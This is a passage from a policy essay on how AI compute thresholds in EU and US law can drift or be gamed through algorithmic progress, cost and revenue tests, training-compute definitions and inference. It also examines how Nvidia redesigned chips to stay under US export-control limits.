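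Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes imply that g is between 16 and 60.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale and fits a statistical model to them. Its main estimate of progress is 6 times a year, according to Ho's table of published figures, but another way of fitting the data gives 20. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same.

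The next table applies these rates to a model that needs 2 × 10^25 operations today. The last column shows how long it would be until a developer could match the model with 10^25 operations, which does not exceed the European threshold.

| Source | Reduction in compute per year | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 months |
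| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

Comparing released models can give absurd results when there are few of them. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that improvement every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Companies also differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, so some of the apparent progress over time may be a difference between companies. Correcting for this could make one of Ho's estimates up to nine times smaller. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

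The price of running models is a second line of evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the improvement was about 3 times a year after limiting the analysis to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This supports the view that progress is fast, but a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

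Experiments suggest that the older estimates did not measure a steady flow of inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each contributed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain.

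Much of the rest came from improvements that save more compute as models get larger. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

This matters to a developer who keeps training runs below a threshold to avoid the law. If efficiency gains depend on scale, that developer misses the gains that come from training larger models and may progress more slowly than the industry-wide estimates suggest. But the evidence is thin at the sizes the laws cover. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the European threshold, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10^23.

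*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect" of efficiency gains, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which each developer gets a better model for the same investment. The companies with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, and smaller ones follow as the cost falls. Leading models can therefore stay far above a threshold while smaller developers match last year's capabilities with models below it.

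Whether this is a problem depends on what the law is meant to catch. The AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model that reaches an old capability with 9 × 10^24 operations is no longer at the frontier, so leaving it out is not a serious failure by that standard. But if a capability is dangerous in itself, it remains dangerous when developers can reach it with less computation. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators would then have to lower the threshold, and that small, unmonitored computing clusters would eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

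The most advanced model is not always trained with the most compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though OpenAI likely trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI putting more work into post-training (the stage after a model's main training run) on a smaller model.

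### A count and a cost in one law

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to a two-metal standard than any current AI law. It would have applied to a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. These figures imply a legal ratio of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Whenever the market price differed from that ratio, one threshold would have been easier to stay under than the other.

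Under the H100 assumptions used to compare precisions, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at 16 bits and about $70 million at 8 bits. A run slightly above 10^26 operations would therefore have fallen under the law at 16 bits but not at 8 bits.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, got a similar figure of $69 million for 8-bit training on H100s in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He estimated $119 million for 16-bit training on the older A100. He also suggested adding 50% for bugs and other failures, which would bring the H100 figure to $104 million. The outcome could have depended on whether failed runs counted toward the cost.

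Let N be the number of operations and c the market price of 10^18 operations in dollars. The cost exceeds $100 million when N is greater than 10^26 ÷ c. A law that requires both conditions therefore applies when

N > max(10^26, 10^26 ÷ c)

A law that requires either condition applies when

N > min(10^26, 10^26 ÷ c)

| Price of 10^18 operations | Law applies above, if it requires both | Law applies above, if it requires either |
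|---|---|---|
| $1.40 (H100, 16-bit) | 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 (the implied legal ratio) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.70 (H100, 8-bit) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.35 (8-bit, after prices halve) | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

If a law applies only when a developer exceeds both limits, the developer can avoid it by staying under whichever limit is easier to meet, much as a French debtor could pay in whichever metal was cheaper. If exceeding either limit is enough, the developer has to stay under both, so the stricter limit determines whether the law applies.

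The cost test in SB 1047 would also have reversed the incentive on precision, because cheaper arithmetic could have taken a model outside the law, which it cannot do when a law counts only operations. Suppose a developer planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits, at a cost of $168 million. If matching that model at 8 bits took 5 percent more operations, the count would rise to 1.26 × 10^26, but the cost would fall to about $88 million and the law would no longer apply. Most developers would make the switch anyway, since it saves $80 million even without counting the cost of complying with the law.

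Training costs would have fallen even for developers who stayed with 16-bit arithmetic. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, prices would fall by about a third each year and the 16-bit run would drop from $140 million to $100 million in about ten months. After that, the effective threshold would rise every year without any decision by a regulator. The bill valued computing at average cloud prices when training began, so a company that owned unusually cheap chips could not lower the figure by using its own costs.

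The cost test sensibly spared smaller companies that a compute threshold alone would have reached as chips got cheaper. But requiring both conditions also let increasingly large training runs go uncovered as prices fell. Covering any run that met either condition would have prevented this, although it would also have covered inefficient runs that cost a lot and produced weaker models.

### Revenue tests

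California's SB 53 uses a company's revenue where SB 1047 used the cost of a training run, and its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. As under SB 1047, staying below one of the two limits, here compute or revenue, is enough to avoid these duties, but chip prices and the choice of precision do not affect revenue. A company cannot exchange revenue for operations within a training run, so there is no ratio to exploit. A company with sales of $520 million would have to give up $20 million of them to get under the revenue limit, which the saving in legal costs would rarely justify. Moving the sales to a subsidiary would not help because affiliates' revenue counts too.

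Revenue tests also change in reach over time, but in the opposite direction from a cost test, because more AI companies pass a fixed $500 million threshold as they grow and prices in general rise. The rule also takes effect with a delay. A start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not have the heavier duties until January 2028, however capable its models were before then.

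The revenue test in SB 53 does not correct for better algorithms, because a company that trains only below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer under the law, however large it is. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI suggested that lawmakers could regulate whole organisations, which would make the exact definition of training compute less important. A revenue test without a compute threshold would regulate whole organisations, but it could also cover large companies whose models pose little risk.

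### Drift and deliberate avoidance

Cheaper chips alone are not regulatory arbitrage under an ordinary compute threshold, because they bring more developers under the law. They would have taken developers out of SB 1047's scope, but a company that simply paid less to carry out the same plans would not have been engaging in arbitrage, since it would not have rearranged anything. Nor is it arbitrage when a developer adopts a better algorithm to save money and ends up below the threshold.

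Heim and Koessler take the same view of better algorithms. The AI researcher Sara Hooker is more critical of compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler's summary of her 2024 paper, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the limited purpose thresholds should have, which is to select models for closer examination.

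The two positions are partly compatible. A threshold can become obsolete without anyone evading it. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms may weaken the link between a given amount of compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually, which is harder to defend given more recent estimates. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, developers need about two years to match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, they need one year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also doubts that a static threshold will remain a useful boundary. Hooker's warning about obsolescence therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024, though a threshold that regulators update often could still work as a filter.

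Drift can also make deliberate avoidance easier. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could wait until better methods achieved the same capability with 10^25. If methods improved threefold a year, the wait would be about two months, and if they improved tenfold, about one. This would be arbitrage in the strict sense, because the developer would be waiting only to avoid the duties. In the earlier invented example, where the duties cost $15 million, waiting two months would save money only if the developer expected the model to earn less than $7.5 million a month. Competitors would also have those two months to improve their own models.

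## Which computation counts as training

Many recent gains in AI came from work outside the main training run. Developers use models to generate training data, and they train models to solve problems with checkable answers or to imitate a stronger model. All of this takes computing power, so whether a model exceeds a threshold depends on which steps the law counts.

Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of computation to include. The European Commission's guidelines add a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and give examples of what to leave out. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still treated the guidelines as current in July 2026.

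This broad rule applies to the threshold of 10^25 operations. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Computation used to generate synthetic data can therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

### From pre-training to distillation

In pre-training, the main training run, a model processes trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict the next one. All of this computation counts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. It also counts, because it updates the model's parameters.

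Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including the computation for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. The provider does not have to count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

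Reinforcement learning scores a model's repeated attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The guidelines do not mention this method, but the parameter updates clearly count as training, and the attempts probably do too, because the model learns from them. The scores often come from a separate model, called a reward model. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the reward model, but not the computation used to run it.

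Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, for instance by averaging them. The provider must add up the compute used to train all of them. A developer who starts a new model from existing parameters must likewise include the compute used to train those parameters.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Training the student counts. The exclusion for the teacher, like the one for reward models, covers only its training, so running the teacher also counts.

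The guidelines also leave out evaluations, safety testing and experiments that help only because the staff learn something from them. They exclude recomputation as well, where a chip repeats part of a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would add about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, a third more work, without changing the finished model.

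### One project under three definitions

Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower count in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would include computation that updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training inputs specific to that model's current state. Casper and colleagues recommended a much broader count, covering all the computation a developer uses on a project. They would exempt open resources that the developer gets free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

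The table applies the three definitions to an invented project.

| Activity | Operations (× 10^24) | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 | counts | no | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | counts | counts | counts |
| Training the teacher model | 20 | no | no | counts |
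| Training reward models | 0.5 | no | no | counts |
| Failed experiments | 4 | no | no | counts |
| **Total** | | **1.1 × 10^25** | **8 × 10^24** | **3.55 × 10^25** |

The broadest total is more than four times the narrowest, and whether the model exceeds the European threshold depends on the definition used. Numerical precision and the Commission's 30 percent margin matter much less.

Casper and colleagues worry that a narrow definition would lead developers to shift work into exempt activities. Erben and colleagues think any definition creates an incentive for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". They expect regulators to have to revisit the definition often.

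A definition can also count too much computation. Erben and colleagues describe a model assembled from ten others, each trained with 10^25 operations. Together they used 10^26, but the combined model may be little more capable than its parts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, though they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation. The Commission chose to count all the components, which prevents this but discourages developers from combining models even when it would be useful.

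### The dispute over synthetic data

Before the guidelines came out, industry objected to counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that they cannot isolate the computation behind the part they do use.

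Erben and colleagues also wanted to exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data, though they acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting it. They compared generating a synthetic dataset to collecting ordinary data, because the same dataset can train many models. They also noted that the computation needed for each sample kept depends on how many others the developer rejects. A developer who keeps one answer in 100 uses ten times as much computation per kept answer as one who keeps one in ten.

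The Commission's rule deals with the last objection because a developer that counts every sample needs only the total computation its generating models used, not a separate figure for each sample it keeps. The industry objection is harder to answer when a dataset serves several models, because the guidelines have no rule for dividing the computation among them. The guidelines also require developers to separate discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments in generating data, which do not, although the two can look similar in practice.

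A developer that pays for answers from another company's model doesn't know how many operations producing them took. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price.

Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent of the model's pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI's essay with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. The essay calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. For most models, leaving out synthetic data would probably change the total compute by less than the Commission's 30 percent margin, but synthetic data's share could grow.

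The exclusion for public data is odd because the same text counts if its developer keeps it private but not if the developer publishes it. Casper and colleagues saw this problem with open resources generally, and suggested that regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months.

### The teacher's training

Leaving out the teacher's training can remove far more computation from the total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 percent of the computation used to train BERT. Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones.

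Reported costs can mislead for the same reason. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer put its direct cost at less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, V3's teacher model.

There are reasonable grounds for excluding the teacher's training compute. If one teacher trains ten students, adding all of that compute to each student's total would count the same operations ten times. Erben and colleagues also found no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher's training. But excluding the compute gives the teacher's training a weight of zero, which is certainly too low.

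A developer with its own teacher may gain less from the exclusion than one would expect from the arithmetic. If it offers in Europe a teacher trained with more than 10^25 operations, it already has the duties for that model. Even a teacher that it never sells might be covered, because the guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether training a student qualifies.

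It is also uncertain whether the student is legally a separate model. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they cite distillation as a reason for this broad view. On that reading, a student could inherit its teacher's status. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) similarly reads the general-purpose test as covering smaller versions of a qualifying model. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction to leave out the teacher's training, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

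New York's original RAISE Act avoided the problem by covering any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this provision and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

### Modifying another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model trained by others becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

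Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. A third of the model's training compute is 3 × 10^24 operations.

| Who modifies the model | Added operations | Combined total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The model exceeds the threshold |
| An outside company | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The company does not become a provider |
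| An outside company | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | The company becomes a provider, and its model appears to exceed the threshold |

The first two rows show the same amount of training but different legal results. The original provider could not get the second result by hiring a contractor, because the guidelines count work done on its behalf as its own.

If the original model already has systemic risk, an outside company that passes the one-third test must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk. In other cases, it only has to document its own changes, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold as its limit instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If such a model was trained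 with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that knew this figure would have a limit of 10^25, three times as high.

The one-third test assumes that large changes in capability need a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, using about a fifth of the computation used to pre-train its base model. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent. An outside company that trained someone else's model this way would remain below one third. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the test is only indicative and the legal question is whether the change was significant.

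According to the position paper from the lobby register, adding the original training to later changes could discourage small safety improvements to models just under the threshold. The one-third test largely protects outside companies from this, but an original provider still has to count its own safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions, because training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. Their argument seems stronger for training, while the guidelines already have an exemption for testing.

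### The American wording

The American state laws are much less detailed. California's statute, in the text AGORA reproduces, lists reinforcement learning among the later steps that count, unlike the European guidelines. The statute does not mention synthetic data, distillation, merging or reward models.

The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* interprets New York's law as counting training computation the same way. Cooley notes that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could take a model over 10^26 operations even if pre-training did not.

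It is debatable whether the computing power used to "train" a model includes the power used to generate synthetic data. A developer could argue that it does not, because the statute lists the later steps that count and synthetic data generation is not among them. A regulator could answer that the list covers changes to an existing model and does not limit what counts as part of the original training run.

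California has no one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. The natural reading is that lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model does not make a company a frontier developer. Cooley still advises companies that modify such models to check whether the law covers them.

### How developers divide their computation

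When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. It therefore hardly mattered whether the rest counted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still fits this pattern. Erben and colleagues estimate that its fine-tuning used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, around 1 percent of its pre-training compute.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 20 percent of its training compute after pre-training, mostly to improve reasoning. Epoch AI wrote later that year that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training started at 10 percent of pre-training, it would catch up in four to seven months at those rates. Growth that fast cannot continue for long after that, because both stages need the same chips.

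Most leading developers do not publish how they split their training compute, so it is hard to establish how far the shift toward post-training has gone by late 2026. GPT-5's heavier emphasis on post-training is one sign of it.

Final training runs also account for only part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Roughly $2 billion of that went to running models for users, and only a minority of the rest went to the final training of released models. Much of the remainder paid for research and experiments, which the European count largely leaves out.

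The move towards reinforcement learning also changes how much capability each counted operation adds. The laws count operations in pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, just as they ignore differences in numerical precision, but an operation spent on reasoning training currently adds more capability. An older example from Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10 percent as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, and thinks the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

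This advantage is limited because reinforcement learning needs a capable base model, and its clearest gains are in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Erben and colleagues describe a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where about 2 percent more computation raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. Small models trained this way still seem to reason less flexibly across different subjects than larger ones.

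### Computation after release

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it answers or acts. A reasoning model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, trying several solutions or searching through possible moves. The compute thresholds don't count any of this once the model is in use.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move in those games, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search, about 540 times the 10^11 or so it used to learn from the move. Erben and colleagues would count the search as training compute because the program used the results to update its parameters. The same search does not count as training compute when the finished program runs it in a match against a person.

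In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how well inference can replace training. He trained programs of many sizes to play Hex, a simpler board game than Go. A program with one tenth as much training needed about 15 times as much search on every move to play equally well.

For language models, the rate depends on how difficult the task is. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave a small model extra computation to solve mathematics problems. On problems it could already solve some of the time, it outperformed a model 14 times larger at the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little, and more pre-training was the better use of computation. Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

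These experiments used small or older systems, so their exact rates may not apply to current models. The o1 comparison does not give a rate, because OpenAI changed both the training and the amount of reasoning per answer.

A developer uses compute for training once but for inference with every answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so writing 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning for each answer adds 2 × 10^14 operations. After 25 billion answers, the extra reasoning has used 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that total in about eight months, while one that gives 100,000 a day would need almost 700 years.

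Replacing training with inference is therefore much cheaper for a model that few people use than for a popular chatbot. This is a problem for laws aimed at catastrophic misuse, because a few successful answers might be enough to cause serious harm.

Erben and colleagues would nevertheless leave inference out of a threshold aimed at developers, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much to buy. Regulators also cannot measure inference before release, when the duties need to begin. Tools add to the difficulty. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without, although its training was the same.

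### Which exclusions leave a gap

An exclusion works like the mint's overpriced silver only if developers can use the excluded computation in place of computation that counts. They can't use recomputation this way, because repeating a calculation doesn't make a model more capable. They mostly can't use evaluations this way either, and counting evaluations would give developers a reason to test less.

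Failed experiments help to build better models, and a developer that spends more on research can find methods that need less computation in the final run. But the result is uncertain, and a successful method benefits every later model. The exclusion exists mainly because regulators can't measure how many of the operations belong to each model. Casper and colleagues' objection is stronger when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the best. This resembles generating 100 samples and keeping ten, and in that case the Commission counts the computation for all 100.

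The compute used to generate public synthetic data is also hard to measure, although the developer that generated the data knows how much compute that took. Whether to count the training of reward models is less clear. In one published recipe that Erben and colleagues analysed, training a model on human-style preferences took only about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the total. But Epoch AI notes that a reward model can require millions of sample answers, and that OpenAI's researchers credited one for part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If reward models keep growing, leaving out their training will become harder to defend.

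Computation used to train a teacher model and computation used for inference after release are the closest parallels to a mispriced metal, because both can replace some of the training that counts, and both have a weight of zero. But developers use them mostly for commercial reasons. They distil models to make them cheaper to run, and they sell longer reasoning because customers pay for better answers. By the strict definition this is drift, not arbitrage, even though it lowers the counted computation for a given capability.

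Developers also face two limits that a silver dealer in 1873 did not. Distillation depends on somebody first training a strong teacher model, usually with enough computation to come under the law. Inference doesn't require a teacher, but its cost rises with use.

The Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. Frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could plan a model under one definition and find, before release, that a new one brings the model under the law.

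## Whether companies have designed to the limits

Chipmakers also face numerical limits, and their responses are easier to observe than those of AI developers, who rarely publish their training compute. American export rules restrict sales to China of AI chips above certain levels of performance. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications because buyers need to know what the chips can do, so anyone can compare them with the rules.

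### The first limits and the A800

The US Commerce Department set the first limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October of that year. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

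The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. It was twice as fast at 8 bits, so its score was the same. If a chip's score varied by format, the highest counted. The bureau took the speeds from manufacturers' manuals and brochures. The A100's link to other chips ran at exactly 600 GB/s and its score was only 4 percent above the limit, so officials had probably based both limits on it.

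Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could escape it by changing either feature. Nvidia slowed the link and left the chips' arithmetic speed unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with a 400 GB/s link, and the H800 was a version of the faster H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given developers a similar choice, since it set both a compute threshold and a cost threshold and a model had to meet both to be covered.

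Reuters reported on the A800 a month after the rule came out. Nvidia had started work on it earlier, because the government had told it by letter in August 2022 that it would need licences for the A100 and H100. The H800 followed in March 2023.

A slower link can delay a large training run, which spreads the model over many chips that must keep exchanging results. Software can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek used this method to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the bureau acknowledged that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

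### Density limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October 2023, dropped the condition on link speed, as the law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review both noted. It kept the speed score under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

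TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

| Data-centre chips covered | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller may notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection |
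| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller may notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection |

The A800 and H800 had TPPs of 4,992 and about 15,800, so both now needed licences. The bureau had removed the second condition, which had exempted these chips, without lowering the TPP threshold.

The bureau set the density limit because it expected buyers to combine many small chips to match a restricted one. If Nvidia had divided an H100 into four equal parts, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would have stayed at about 19 and it would still have needed a licence.

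Nvidia responded with the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* explains that the company designed the chip specifically to meet the American limits. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 at which the notification tier begins for less dense chips. At that score, the chip also needed a density below 3.2, and therefore an area of more than 740 square millimetres. The H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but performs 15 percent as much arithmetic. Nvidia couldn't save silicon by making the chip much smaller, because at the same speed it would have been too dense.

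The table compares the chips using Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions. The TPP and density figures follow from the published speeds and areas.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | **400** | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | **400** | 3,350 |
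| H20 | **2,368** | **2.9** | 900 | 4,000 |

Nvidia reduced the figures in bold. In the H20 it restored the fast link, which the rules no longer measured, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new token. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models.

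Nvidia did the same with a gaming chip. The 2023 rule exempted chips not meant for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,280, and in December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The original might still have reached China through the notification procedure, but the new version did not need to go through that procedure.

### How quickly each side moved

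| Chip | From the rule to the first public reports | From those reports to the official response |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H800 | 5 months | 7 months |
| H20 | 3 weeks | 17 months |

News of the H20 came out before the 2023 rule took effect, although customers could not order it until early 2024. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned an AI chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

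According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept or improved those features. According to Becher, the government assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume sales.

Nvidia had already begun work on another design, the RTX 6000D for China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the chip's memory speed was 1,398 GB/s, just below the 1,400 GB/s limit that the April restrictions had introduced.

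Nvidia could respond within weeks because it was modifying chips it already made. The government had to find out how useful the modified chips were, agree on a new measure and write a rule. The Latin Monetary Union acted faster than that. France limited silver coinage within about eight months of the silver rush, and quotas followed five months later. But the union's members only had to stop coining silver, while the Commerce Department was trying to keep the trade in less capable chips going.

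### The chip rules in late 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews license applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

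The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is close to the limit, but this is not evidence that AMD redesigned the chip, because AMD was selling it before the limit existed and the bureau named it as an example of what the policy covered.

The 2026 policy also makes a chip like the H20 much harder to sell. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip that nobody buys in the United States has a quota of zero. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. These conditions apply regardless of which features the limits measure.

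Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies could also avoid the limits by renting chips abroad. The bureau mentioned reports of this in its 2023 rule, but the controls on it took effect only on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The department wanted to prevent the use of remote computing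 to circumvent the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H100s or 86 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model that reaches the European threshold without exceeding the limit.

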